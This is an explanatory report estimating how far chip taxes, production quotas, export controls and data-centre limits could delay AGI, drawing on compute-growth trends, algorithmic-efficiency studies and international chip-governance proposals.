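# Whether dearer or scarcer chips would delay AGI built from new designs

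## What is being asked, and what does slower hardware progress mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence with roughly the breadth of a person's. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the performance of a median human across a very broad set of cognitive tasks. One of the two main proposals for reaching AGI is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which would mean scanning a particular brain and running a detailed computer model of it. The other is de novo AGI, in which people design and train a system without using an individual brain as the template.

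Around 2010, writers on AI risk began to ask whether slower progress in computer hardware would delay both de novo AGI and emulation, or only emulation, which seemed to need far more computing power. Gwern's essay *Slowing Moore's Law* argued that it would make emulation less likely to arrive first. De novo AGI has since turned out to need a lot of hardware too. *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, at about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s. The H100 is a chip built for training and running AI models. Governments can tax such chips, ration them or stop their export, and this report asks whether doing so would delay de novo AGI, and by how much.

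One intuition is that researchers already have the right methods and only need enough computing power to scale them up, so AGI will come when the hardware allows. The opposite intuition is that researchers still lack the necessary ideas, and more expensive chips would change little until someone has those ideas.

"AGI built from new designs" can mean two things. In the broad sense, it covers anything that is not a copy of a brain, including today's neural networks. In the narrow sense, it means a method that nobody has yet discovered. This report uses the broad sense because it fits what the laboratories are building. AGI in the narrow sense is still possible. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether today's methods can reach AGI, and they regard the compute needs of any successor as hard to predict. They also suspect that researchers may recognise a new paradigm only after someone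 has tried it at sufficient scale, in which case even an undiscovered method would still need chips.

### Compute and effective compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use for AI. They measure it in chips or in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that the image-recognition network AlexNet took 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to train in 2012, and that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2020, about 660,000 times as much.

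Training compute is the compute a developer uses to produce a given model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas for better algorithms, before and alongside the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments. Final runs would also make up a larger share if measured in FLOP rather than spending, because chips tend to stand idle more during experiments. Still, a shortage of chips would limit research as well as the size of the next model.

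Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a unit of training compute yields, given the methods of the day. Multiplying the two gives a single measure:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a new method halves the FLOP needed to reach a given test score. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the new method then counts as 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the old one. This figure is defined as physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the definition leaves open whether the two change independently. If finding better algorithms takes many experiments, fewer chips would lower both.

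### What drives the growth of training compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. The compute in a training run equals the dollars spent on it times price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in compute, close to the observed fivefold growth.

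The cost of a training run also depends on a third factor, how long the run lasts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, multiply the chip-hours a run uses by a price per chip-hour, so a run that lasts twice as long on the same machines costs twice as much. They estimate that the cluster behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the run's share of that hardware's value, plus energy, came to only $40 million. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the hardware cost of leading clusters grew 1.9-fold a year, more slowly than the cost of runs, and they give the growing length of runs as one reason.

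Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold annual growth in training spending by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold growth in spending per day of training. Annual growth in training compute is therefore the product of 1.49 for price-performance, 2.5 for daily spending and 1.4 for run length. The table shows what happens to training compute when one or more of these stops growing and the others continue.

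| What stops growing | Growth of training compute per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.2× | 4.2 |
| Price-performance | 3.5× | 5.5 |
| Run length | 3.7× | 5.3 |
| Price-performance and run length | 2.5× | 7.5 |
| Daily spending and run length | 1.49× | 17.3 |

So if chips stopped getting better value tomorrow and budgets kept rising as they have, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year. It would double about every six and a half months, instead of about every five as it does now. Measured in doublings, growth would continue at about three quarters of its current rate. A thousandfold increase would take roughly 16 months longer, which is a modest delay given that chips would have stopped improving completely.

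The inputs are less precise than the table suggests. Epoch AI calculates price-performance by adding up the rated performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. The 90 percent confidence interval on its growth runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, it would therefore grow between 3.0-fold and 3.7-fold without the gains in price-performance. Those gains have also been uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. A slowdown of a year or two could be hard to tell from an ordinary gap between chip generations.

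Splitting the growth by chip speed instead of price gives a similar answer. Epoch AI attributes the growth since 2018 to faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer runs (1.53-fold), so faster chips account for a little over a quarter of it. Speed and price-performance differ because better chips have also become more expensive. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

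The table's results depend most on the assumption that spending keeps rising. Spending cannot grow rapidly forever, because a training run cannot cost more than the world economy produces. If price-performance is then the only one of the three factors still growing, a thousandfold increase takes 17 years (last row), and a halt in chip improvement would stop the growth altogether. Slower hardware progress therefore matters much more to someone who expects AGI in the 2040s than to someone who expects it in 2029.

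The length of training runs may level off sooner. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. It expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Developers could respond by training on more chips at once.

Two effects would offset part of the loss from slower hardware progress. First, the nine-month limit would lengthen, because it depends on how fast hardware improves. Dividing one year by the sum of the growth rates of algorithms and hardware (ln 3 + ln 1.35) reproduces Epoch AI's central figure of 8.6 months, and with hardware at a standstill the same calculation gives about 11 months. Second, chips would hold their value longer. In the cost estimates of Cottier and colleagues, a chip loses 28 percent of its value in a year because better ones come along. If none came, owners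 would have less reason to replace it.

Slower hardware progress would, however, make electricity a tighter constraint. Pilz and colleagues found that computation per watt in leading AI supercomputers has grown by a factor of 1.34 each year, almost entirely because of new chips. They already regard power as the main obstacle to continued growth, and project that the leading system will need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if trends hold. Without better chips, every doubling of a cluster's compute would double the power it needs, so a developer that could afford the chips might not be able to get enough electricity to run them.

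### Dearer chips and scarcer chips

"Slowing hardware progress" covers policies that act on different factors. A price measure, such as a tax, a tariff or the end of a subsidy, makes compute more expensive, but buyers can still have as many chips as they are willing to pay for. A supply measure, such as a quota or an export control, limits how many chips companies may make, sell or install, regardless of how much buyers offer.

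If buyers bore all of a 50 percent tax on AI hardware and kept their planned budgets, each dollar would buy a third less compute. Price-performance would drop to its level of about a year earlier, then resume growing from there. With training compute growing fivefold a year, laboratories would reach any given size of training run about three months later. The delay would not grow unless the tax rate kept rising or buyers cut their planned spending.

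Once a quota is reached, extra spending buys the industry no more chips. It only raises the price or moves chips from one company to another, so growth in spending, the largest of the three factors, stops adding to the total. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. A quota that froze those sales at their present level would still let the world's stock of compute grow, but by the same amount each quarter instead of by an increasing amount. Much would depend on the unit, because a quota on the number of chips, unlike one on FLOP per second, would let designers keep adding computing power by improving each chip.

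Slowing the invention of better chips also differs from limiting the production of existing designs. If a government cut its support for semiconductor research, invention would slow, but factories would go on making current models, perhaps a little more cheaply as they refined the process, and the stock of compute would keep growing with spending. That case corresponds to the second row of the table. A cap on production leaves research alone and restricts the number of chips that any budget can buy. Rising spending has contributed more to the growth of training compute than better hardware has, so a cap on production could in principle slow that growth much more than a halt to invention would.

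### From a chip measure to a date

Any such measure has to meet three conditions to delay AGI. First, it has to reduce the compute that laboratories can use, which it may fail to do if they raise their budgets, divert chips from serving customers or buy in another country. Second, the loss of compute has to slow AI progress, through smaller training runs or fewer experiments, by more than better algorithms can make up. Third, the slower progress has to make AGI arrive later. The length of the delay depends on how far off AGI is and whether progress catches up once the measure ends. For example, a measure that permanently halved the pace of progress from today would delay AGI by two years if it was otherwise two years off, and by twenty years if it was twenty years off.

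A forecasting model that Epoch AI published in 2023 puts the chain into a formula. It concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution, and it places the arrival in the first year *t* in which

*A<sub>t</sub>* × *I<sub>t</sub>* × *F<sub>t</sub>* > *T*

Here *I* is the money invested in a training run and *F* is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, so their product is physical compute. *A* is the gain from better algorithms, which converts physical compute into effective compute, and *T* is the effective compute that transformative AI requires. A tax lowers *F*, while a quota caps the product of *I* and *F*.

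The formula also shows where people disagree. Epoch AI extrapolated investment, hardware and algorithms separately from past trends, so slowing the hardware in its model does not change the path of *A*. Someone who thinks algorithmic progress depends on experiments would expect *A* to fall along with *F*, and would predict a longer delay. Someone who thinks AGI requires an idea nobody has had yet would object to *T*, because on that view no amount of effective compute is enough without it.

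## Can taxes, quotas or export limits make AI compute scarcer?

A government can try to make compute scarcer for AI laboratories by taxing chips, capping chip production, restricting chipmaking machines, controlling where chips go, or limiting the data centres that house them. Several of these measures already exist, although governments mostly adopted them to protect their own industries or hold back a rival. How scarce each measure would make compute depends on how soon it takes effect and how easily buyers can get round it.

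### A tax on chips

Suppose a tax doubles the price that buyers pay for AI chips. How much less they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of −1, buyers spend the same total as before, so a doubled price halves their purchases. If compute would otherwise double every six months, halving purchases permanently sets the path back by about six months. The general rule, for a constant elasticity, is

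delay = doubling time × size of the elasticity × log<sub>2</sub>(new price / old price)

The table applies the rule to two price rises, with a doubling time of six months.

| Elasticity | Purchases after a 25% price rise | Delay | Purchases after the price doubles | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 89% | 1.0 months | 71% | 3 months |
| −1 | 80% | 1.9 months | 50% | 6 months |
| −2 | 64% | 3.9 months | 25% | 12 months |

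Six months is a round figure. If compute grew at the rate given earlier for chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, it would double about every nine months, and halving purchases would cause a nine-month delay.

The full delay would also take time to appear, because a tax does not affect the chips that laboratories already own. If those stay in use, the total stock in the example would be 25 percent below its untaxed level after six months, 37.5 percent after a year and 47 percent after two years, with the gap approaching a limit of 50 percent.

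The delay from a cap on growth keeps getting longer. If a rule lets compute double only every twelve months instead of every six, a fourfold increase takes two years instead of one, and a thousandfold increase takes ten years instead of five. The tax would delay either increase by at most six months. To match the cap at an elasticity of −1, a tax would have to double the price every year, so that after five years chips cost 32 times what they otherwise would.

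The elasticity of demand for AI chips is uncertain. A laboratory that expects enormous profits from reaching AGI first might buy almost as many chips at double the price, while a cloud company might cancel a data centre that was barely worth building. CCIA, a trade association that opposes chip tariffs, forecasts in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25 percent tariff on semiconductors and servers would amount to a 15.6 percent tax on building US data centres and put at risk about $900 billion of investment planned for 2027 to 2031. If companies kept their construction budgets fixed, a 15.6 percent tax would set compute back by five or six weeks.

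CCIA's $900 billion figure comes from a model, so it cannot replace a measured elasticity. It may also overstate the global loss by including data centres that would move to other countries, where they would still add to the world's compute. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that the June version of CCIA's analysis counted capacity that companies would cancel, delay or build elsewhere.

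Sales figures are a poor guide to the elasticity too. CCIA points out that the number of processing units the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. But the newer units did more, and demand for AI was growing anyway, so the figures don't show how buyers would respond to a higher price for the same unit.

If factories are already making as many chips as they can and buyers want more, a tax might not reduce purchases at all. A worldwide tax would come mainly out of the sellers' profits, and would reduce output only if it made production or expansion unprofitable. If a single country imposed the tax, sellers could ship the chips to buyers elsewhere.

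The United States has had a 25 percent tariff on some AI chips since January 2026, but it barely affects American laboratories because it covers a narrow range of chips and exempts those for US data centres, research and startups, among other uses. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. Chinese buyers are more exposed. According to The Korea Herald's *Trump imposes 25% tariff on imports of some AI chips*, the US government began requiring chips made in Taiwan for Chinese customers to pass through the United States for testing, and the tariff is due when they enter.

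Wider tariffs were still only planned in late November 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said a broad semiconductor tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* reported that the government had not yet published the rate, but that Taiwan had already negotiated a zero rate within a quota and at most 15 percent beyond it. The administration also proposed separate tariffs that month for 14 economies. It would exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment for 13 of them, while technology imports from China would face an additional tariff of up to 10 percent, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

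### Limits on chip production

To enforce a production quota, inspectors have to count chips, which is easier for AI chips than for most products because so few companies make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe the supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. Those plants need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, which is also essential to AI chips. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors could tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialised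 circuits. They also note that China is developing its own supply chain, which a quota would have to include.

How soon a measure makes compute scarcer depends on which stage of the build-out it interrupts. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer has to wait for more compute at different scales of investment. The table's last column adds the measures that affect each stage.

| How a developer adds compute | Scale of investment | Lead time | Measures that act here |
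|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero | Limits on rented compute |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year | Taxes, quotas, export controls |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Data-centre limits |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Data-centre and power limits |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | Equipment limits |
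| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | Equipment limits, factory permits |

A limit on chipmaking equipment works slowly because factories can keep running the machines they have. ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a factory then needs time to install them and reach a good yield. A ban on new deliveries would therefore have little effect on chip output for a year or two, then stop it from growing. During that time, manufacturers could get more out of their existing machines or move them from phone chips to AI chips. But the effect of a limit lasts. Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for equipment than for chips because a chip is typically used for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for much longer.

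These lead times suggest that policy on chip factories comes too late if AGI is near. The factories that will supply laboratories for the next few years already exist or are under construction, so subsidising or blocking a new one would make little difference before about 2031. If AGI is decades away, export controls face a different problem, because a country cut off from foreign chips has time to build its own industry, and smugglers and middlemen have a lasting reason to move chips to the highest bidder.

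This argument is much weaker against limits on finished chips, because a quota on the output of existing factories or a ban on selling to certain buyers could take effect within months. The argument also omits timelines between the two extremes. If AGI is five to ten years away, equipment limits have time to work, and a rival industry may not have time to catch up. Chips also don't go to the highest bidder as easily as oil does, because a buyer may distrust hardware from a rival country, and renting compute in another jurisdiction is an imperfect substitute for owning it.

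Epoch AI expects the growth of compute to slow even without new policy. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year, because larger build-outs need new data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Investors want to see returns from one round of construction before they pay for a larger one, so longer lead times slow growth. On past trends, a single laboratory would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and longer lead times would push that to around 2035. The estimate is rough, and some data centres are built much faster than the typical one to two years. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

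Epoch AI also says that laboratories with a limited total stock of chips could keep increasing the compute in their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. They could do the same under a production quota, but they would then run fewer experiments or have less capacity to serve customers.

### Export controls and rented compute

Export controls restrict who can buy chips but don't reduce the number that factories make. If other customers buy the chips that China cannot, the world has as much compute as before, and American laboratories may even have slightly more. The US government has also treated Chinese and American buyers as competing for the same supply. In January 2026 it moved applications to sell China chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Mondaq's *Administration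 Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), exporters must certify that making the chips for China will not take factory capacity away from American buyers.

Export controls can delay AGI worldwide if the country they target would otherwise have built it first, or if losing those customers leads manufacturers to build less capacity. They can also slow a rival enough to make it less risky for the leading country to pause.

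Renting chips has been the main legal way round export limits. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could pay to use the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia or elsewhere. Under longstanding US export guidance, a service providing computational capacity was not itself an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as equivalent to about 750 H100s, whereas a frontier cluster can hold the equivalent of more than a million. Data centres that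 already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule also covers chips that exporters have already delivered.

The rule also applies to companies further up the supply chain. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), factories and packaging companies now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved or authorised the designer. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-related companies.

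Some loopholes remain. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share workloads. A company might therefore rent smaller amounts from unconnected sites, which would be awkward for one large training run but less so for many small experiments. The Vanguard USA also notes an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those behind online shops and social media. Operators would have to make sure that customers who rent under it use the chips for nothing else.

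### Limits on data centres

A government can also let companies buy chips but restrict the buildings, land or electricity they need to run them. A ban on new construction would not affect finished data centres, and it would take a year or more to slow the growth of compute unless it covered projects already under way. Meanwhile, owners could replace old chips in existing buildings with better ones, up to the limit of their power supply. A cap on the electricity a site may use would still allow some growth, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

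AI companies can avoid a national limit by training their models abroad. President Trump has proposed a tax that would make this harder, though its purpose is the opposite of making compute scarcer. According to *ترمب* in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, he said in November 2026 that he would impose a huge tax on American companies that build data centres outside the country. On its own, such a tax would mainly move construction to the United States, but combined with a domestic limit it would leave American companies with fewer places to build. Daily AI News mentions one proposal for a domestic limit, Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres.

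### Two full proposals

The measures in force by late 2026 affect the price or destination of some chips, but none of those described so far limits global chip production or the size of training runs. Two recent proposals would set such limits.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement in November 2025 to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. They describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would also stop progress before AGI systems capable of automating AI research. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Several existing models took more compute to train than the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model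 from 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities declared to an international body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working at half their peak speed, they would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

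The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track the chips. Chip sales between member countries would normally be allowed, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need approval from the executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council could also limit the world's annual chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues include this power mainly to stop a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. If tracking proved impossible, they would consider banning all new AI chips, which would also prevent harmless uses of those chips.

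The draft thus restricts the use of chips much more than their number. It also restricts research on algorithms, because better methods would let developers do more within the same FLOP limit. It depends on nearly every country taking part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was willing to sign such an agreement in 2025.

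Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* on Astral Codex Ten. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either country stop them running. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and would have to prove that they were running the code they claimed.

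Alexander guesses that these rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. In the earlier tax example, a 3 percent rise at an elasticity of −1 delays compute by about a week, so the price increase from registration contributes almost nothing to a ten-year delay. Registration does show the two governments where the chips are, so that they can enforce a ceiling on the compute companies may use for AI development.

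In the scenario, the two countries also limit growth in compute production to fourfold a year. The total computing power of chips sold now grows 2.5-fold a year, so the limit would not slow production today. It would matter if AI and robots had begun to build factories much faster than people can.

Plan A at first exempts phones and laptops. Alexander reports its estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers, which would be hard to do in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, the plan would introduce cap-and-trade, redesigned chips that cannot train AI, or both. Under cap-and-trade, a government issues a fixed number of permits, and manufacturers buy and sell them.

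Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a permit market that would reward efficiency. They want to help smaller developers compete and reduce AI's energy use, rather than delay AGI. More efficient methods would also help laboratories make progress under a cap, so if the scheme succeeded, it would undo some of the delay caused by the cap.

### Surveillance, ordinary computers and concentrated power

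Alexander defends Plan A's chip rules, which critics have called Orwellian, by arguing that governments already regulate many products this way. Companies that make or sell controlled drugs such as Xanax register, submit to inspections and keep records, and most other people hardly notice. He estimates that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of US industries by regulatory burden. He also points out that the US government introduced several similar rules in January 2026, including checks on chip buyers' identity and physical security, with little protest.

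That precedent is narrower than Plan A. The January rules set conditions for exporting certain chips, mainly to China, while Plan A would cover buyers everywhere and let a foreign government halt a domestic data centre. The comparison with drugs fits the paperwork better than it fits the power to halt data centres.

Another objection is that chips are general-purpose, so rules for AI chips would spread to ordinary computers. Alexander answers that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that small chips are a poor substitute, because delays in passing data between them waste much of their computing power. The largest successful training run spread over separate locations has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, he says, and even that used AI chips. This answer is more convincing for phones and most laptops than for powerful desktop machines, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that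 no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their draft avoids having to draw one by limiting the total computing power of a cluster.

A harder objection is that whoever controls access to chips could favour certain companies or silence opponents. To prevent this, Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms and would give smaller countries a share of compute, so that ten or more companies in several countries stay close to the frontier. Alexander supports the plan but has doubts about this part, since a government could adopt the measures that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new models for public download, and leave out the ones that spread it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that compute and unused algorithms would pile up during the pause and give a defector a sudden advantage.

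Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring in their draft agreement. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control superintelligence. Alexander makes a similar comparison with a race that a single company wins. Both arguments depend on a forecast of what happens without controls, so they will do little to persuade someone who expects AI to arrive slowly and from many competing companies.

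## How much of AI progress has come from compute?

How much a chip shortage would slow AI depends on how much of its progress comes from compute and how much from better methods. The two are difficult to separate because they have improved together for more than a decade.

### Separating compute from better methods

Researchers start from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's performance to its training compute when the method stays the same. They then work out how much compute an older method would need to match a newer model.

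Suppose a model trained in 2022 with 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP scores 50 points on a test, and the same method gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A model trained in 2024 with a new method and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP scores 70. The old method would have scored 60 with that much compute, so 10 points of the improvement came from compute and 10 from the new method. To reach 70, the old method would have needed 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The new method used a tenth of that, so efficiency rose 3.2-fold a year over the two years.

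As a formula, with *S* for the score and *F* for training compute:

*S* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the method. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of *e*<sup>Δ*b*/*k*</sup>. In the example, *k* is 4.34 and *b* rises by 5 points a year, so the factor is again 3.2.

The estimated efficiency gain is very sensitive to *k*. If a tenfold increase in compute had added only 5 points, the old method would have scored 55 with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and needed 10<sup>26</sup> to reach 70. The estimated gain would then be 32-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold. The share of the improvement that came from compute would change much less, from a half to a quarter.

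### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a law of this kind to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. Their formula is

*L* = *c*<sub>1</sub> / *N*<sub>eff</sub><sup>*α*</sup> + *c*<sub>2</sub> / *D*<sub>eff</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

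where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, and *D* is the amount of training text. To get the effective quantities, they multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A model from 2020 thus counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than a model from 2015 with the same *N* and *D*. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the growth rates of the two factors add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

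The best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to three. By extrapolation, better algorithms had the same effect from 2014 to 2023 as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Physical compute therefore accounted for 58 percent of the doublings in effective compute.

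Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in loss itself. They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this estimate, larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement. Their share was 59 percent for the step from a 2012 network to one from 2016, and 93 percent for the step from a 2018 model to GPT-3, because spending on compute had risen so much in between.

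These figures assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. But some have better algorithms and data than others, and those laboratories may also have more compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

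The second major estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), covers newer models and a wider range of abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. To find *k*, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and they had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models. They then estimated how fast *b* rose among the leading models. The last column of the table is a further calculation that assumes training compute grows fivefold a year.

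| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly rise in *b* | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress from compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 49% |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 33% |

Averaging the three values of *k* gives an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year, with a range from 1-fold to 50-fold. Including Llama 3.1 raises the estimate because its larger versions improved less with compute than those of the earlier families. Ho and colleagues could not explain this and trusted the Llama 3.1 figures least, but had no strong reason to leave them out.

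The split of progress between compute and algorithms is steadier than the efficiency estimate. With the average *k* of 0.168, growing compute fivefold each year adds 0.27 capability units a year, and better algorithms add 0.30. The total, 0.57, is close to the leading models' measured improvement of 0.55 units a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms were unaffected, progress would continue at about half its current pace.

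Genewein and colleagues reach a similar split by multiplying annual growth of 1.5-fold in hardware price-performance, 2.5-fold in spending and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency. Measured in doublings, algorithms contribute 45 percent of the growth in effective compute, spending 38 percent and cheaper hardware 17 percent. On these figures, if only hardware stopped improving, the direct effect would be to cut that growth by about a sixth.

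MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities falls. For each of several capability levels, its author fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the compute requirement falling 16-fold a year, while an average of the lines, weighted by the author's judgement, shows it falling about 60-fold.

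The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things. The 2024 estimate covers pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, and these improved rapidly after 2023. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gains. The estimates also depend on the performance target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that a demanding target makes algorithms look more important, since an early method might need almost unlimited compute to reach it.

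Epoch AI found published estimates for pre-training ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

These studies divide the credit for past progress between compute and algorithms, but compute was growing throughout the period they cover, so they don't show what would have happened with less of it. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that researchers would not have made most of the algorithmic advances if compute had stayed expensive, because those advances depended on trial and error. If so, the share credited to algorithms overstates how much progress would continue during a compute shortage.

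### Gains that appear only at large scale

A single rate of algorithmic progress also implies that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the 2017 network design used in today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced.

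The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In the fitted scaling laws, the part of the loss that training can reduce is proportional to *F*<sup>−0.093</sup> for the Transformer and *F*<sup>−0.067</sup> for the LSTM, where *F* is compute. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup>, or about 2.4.

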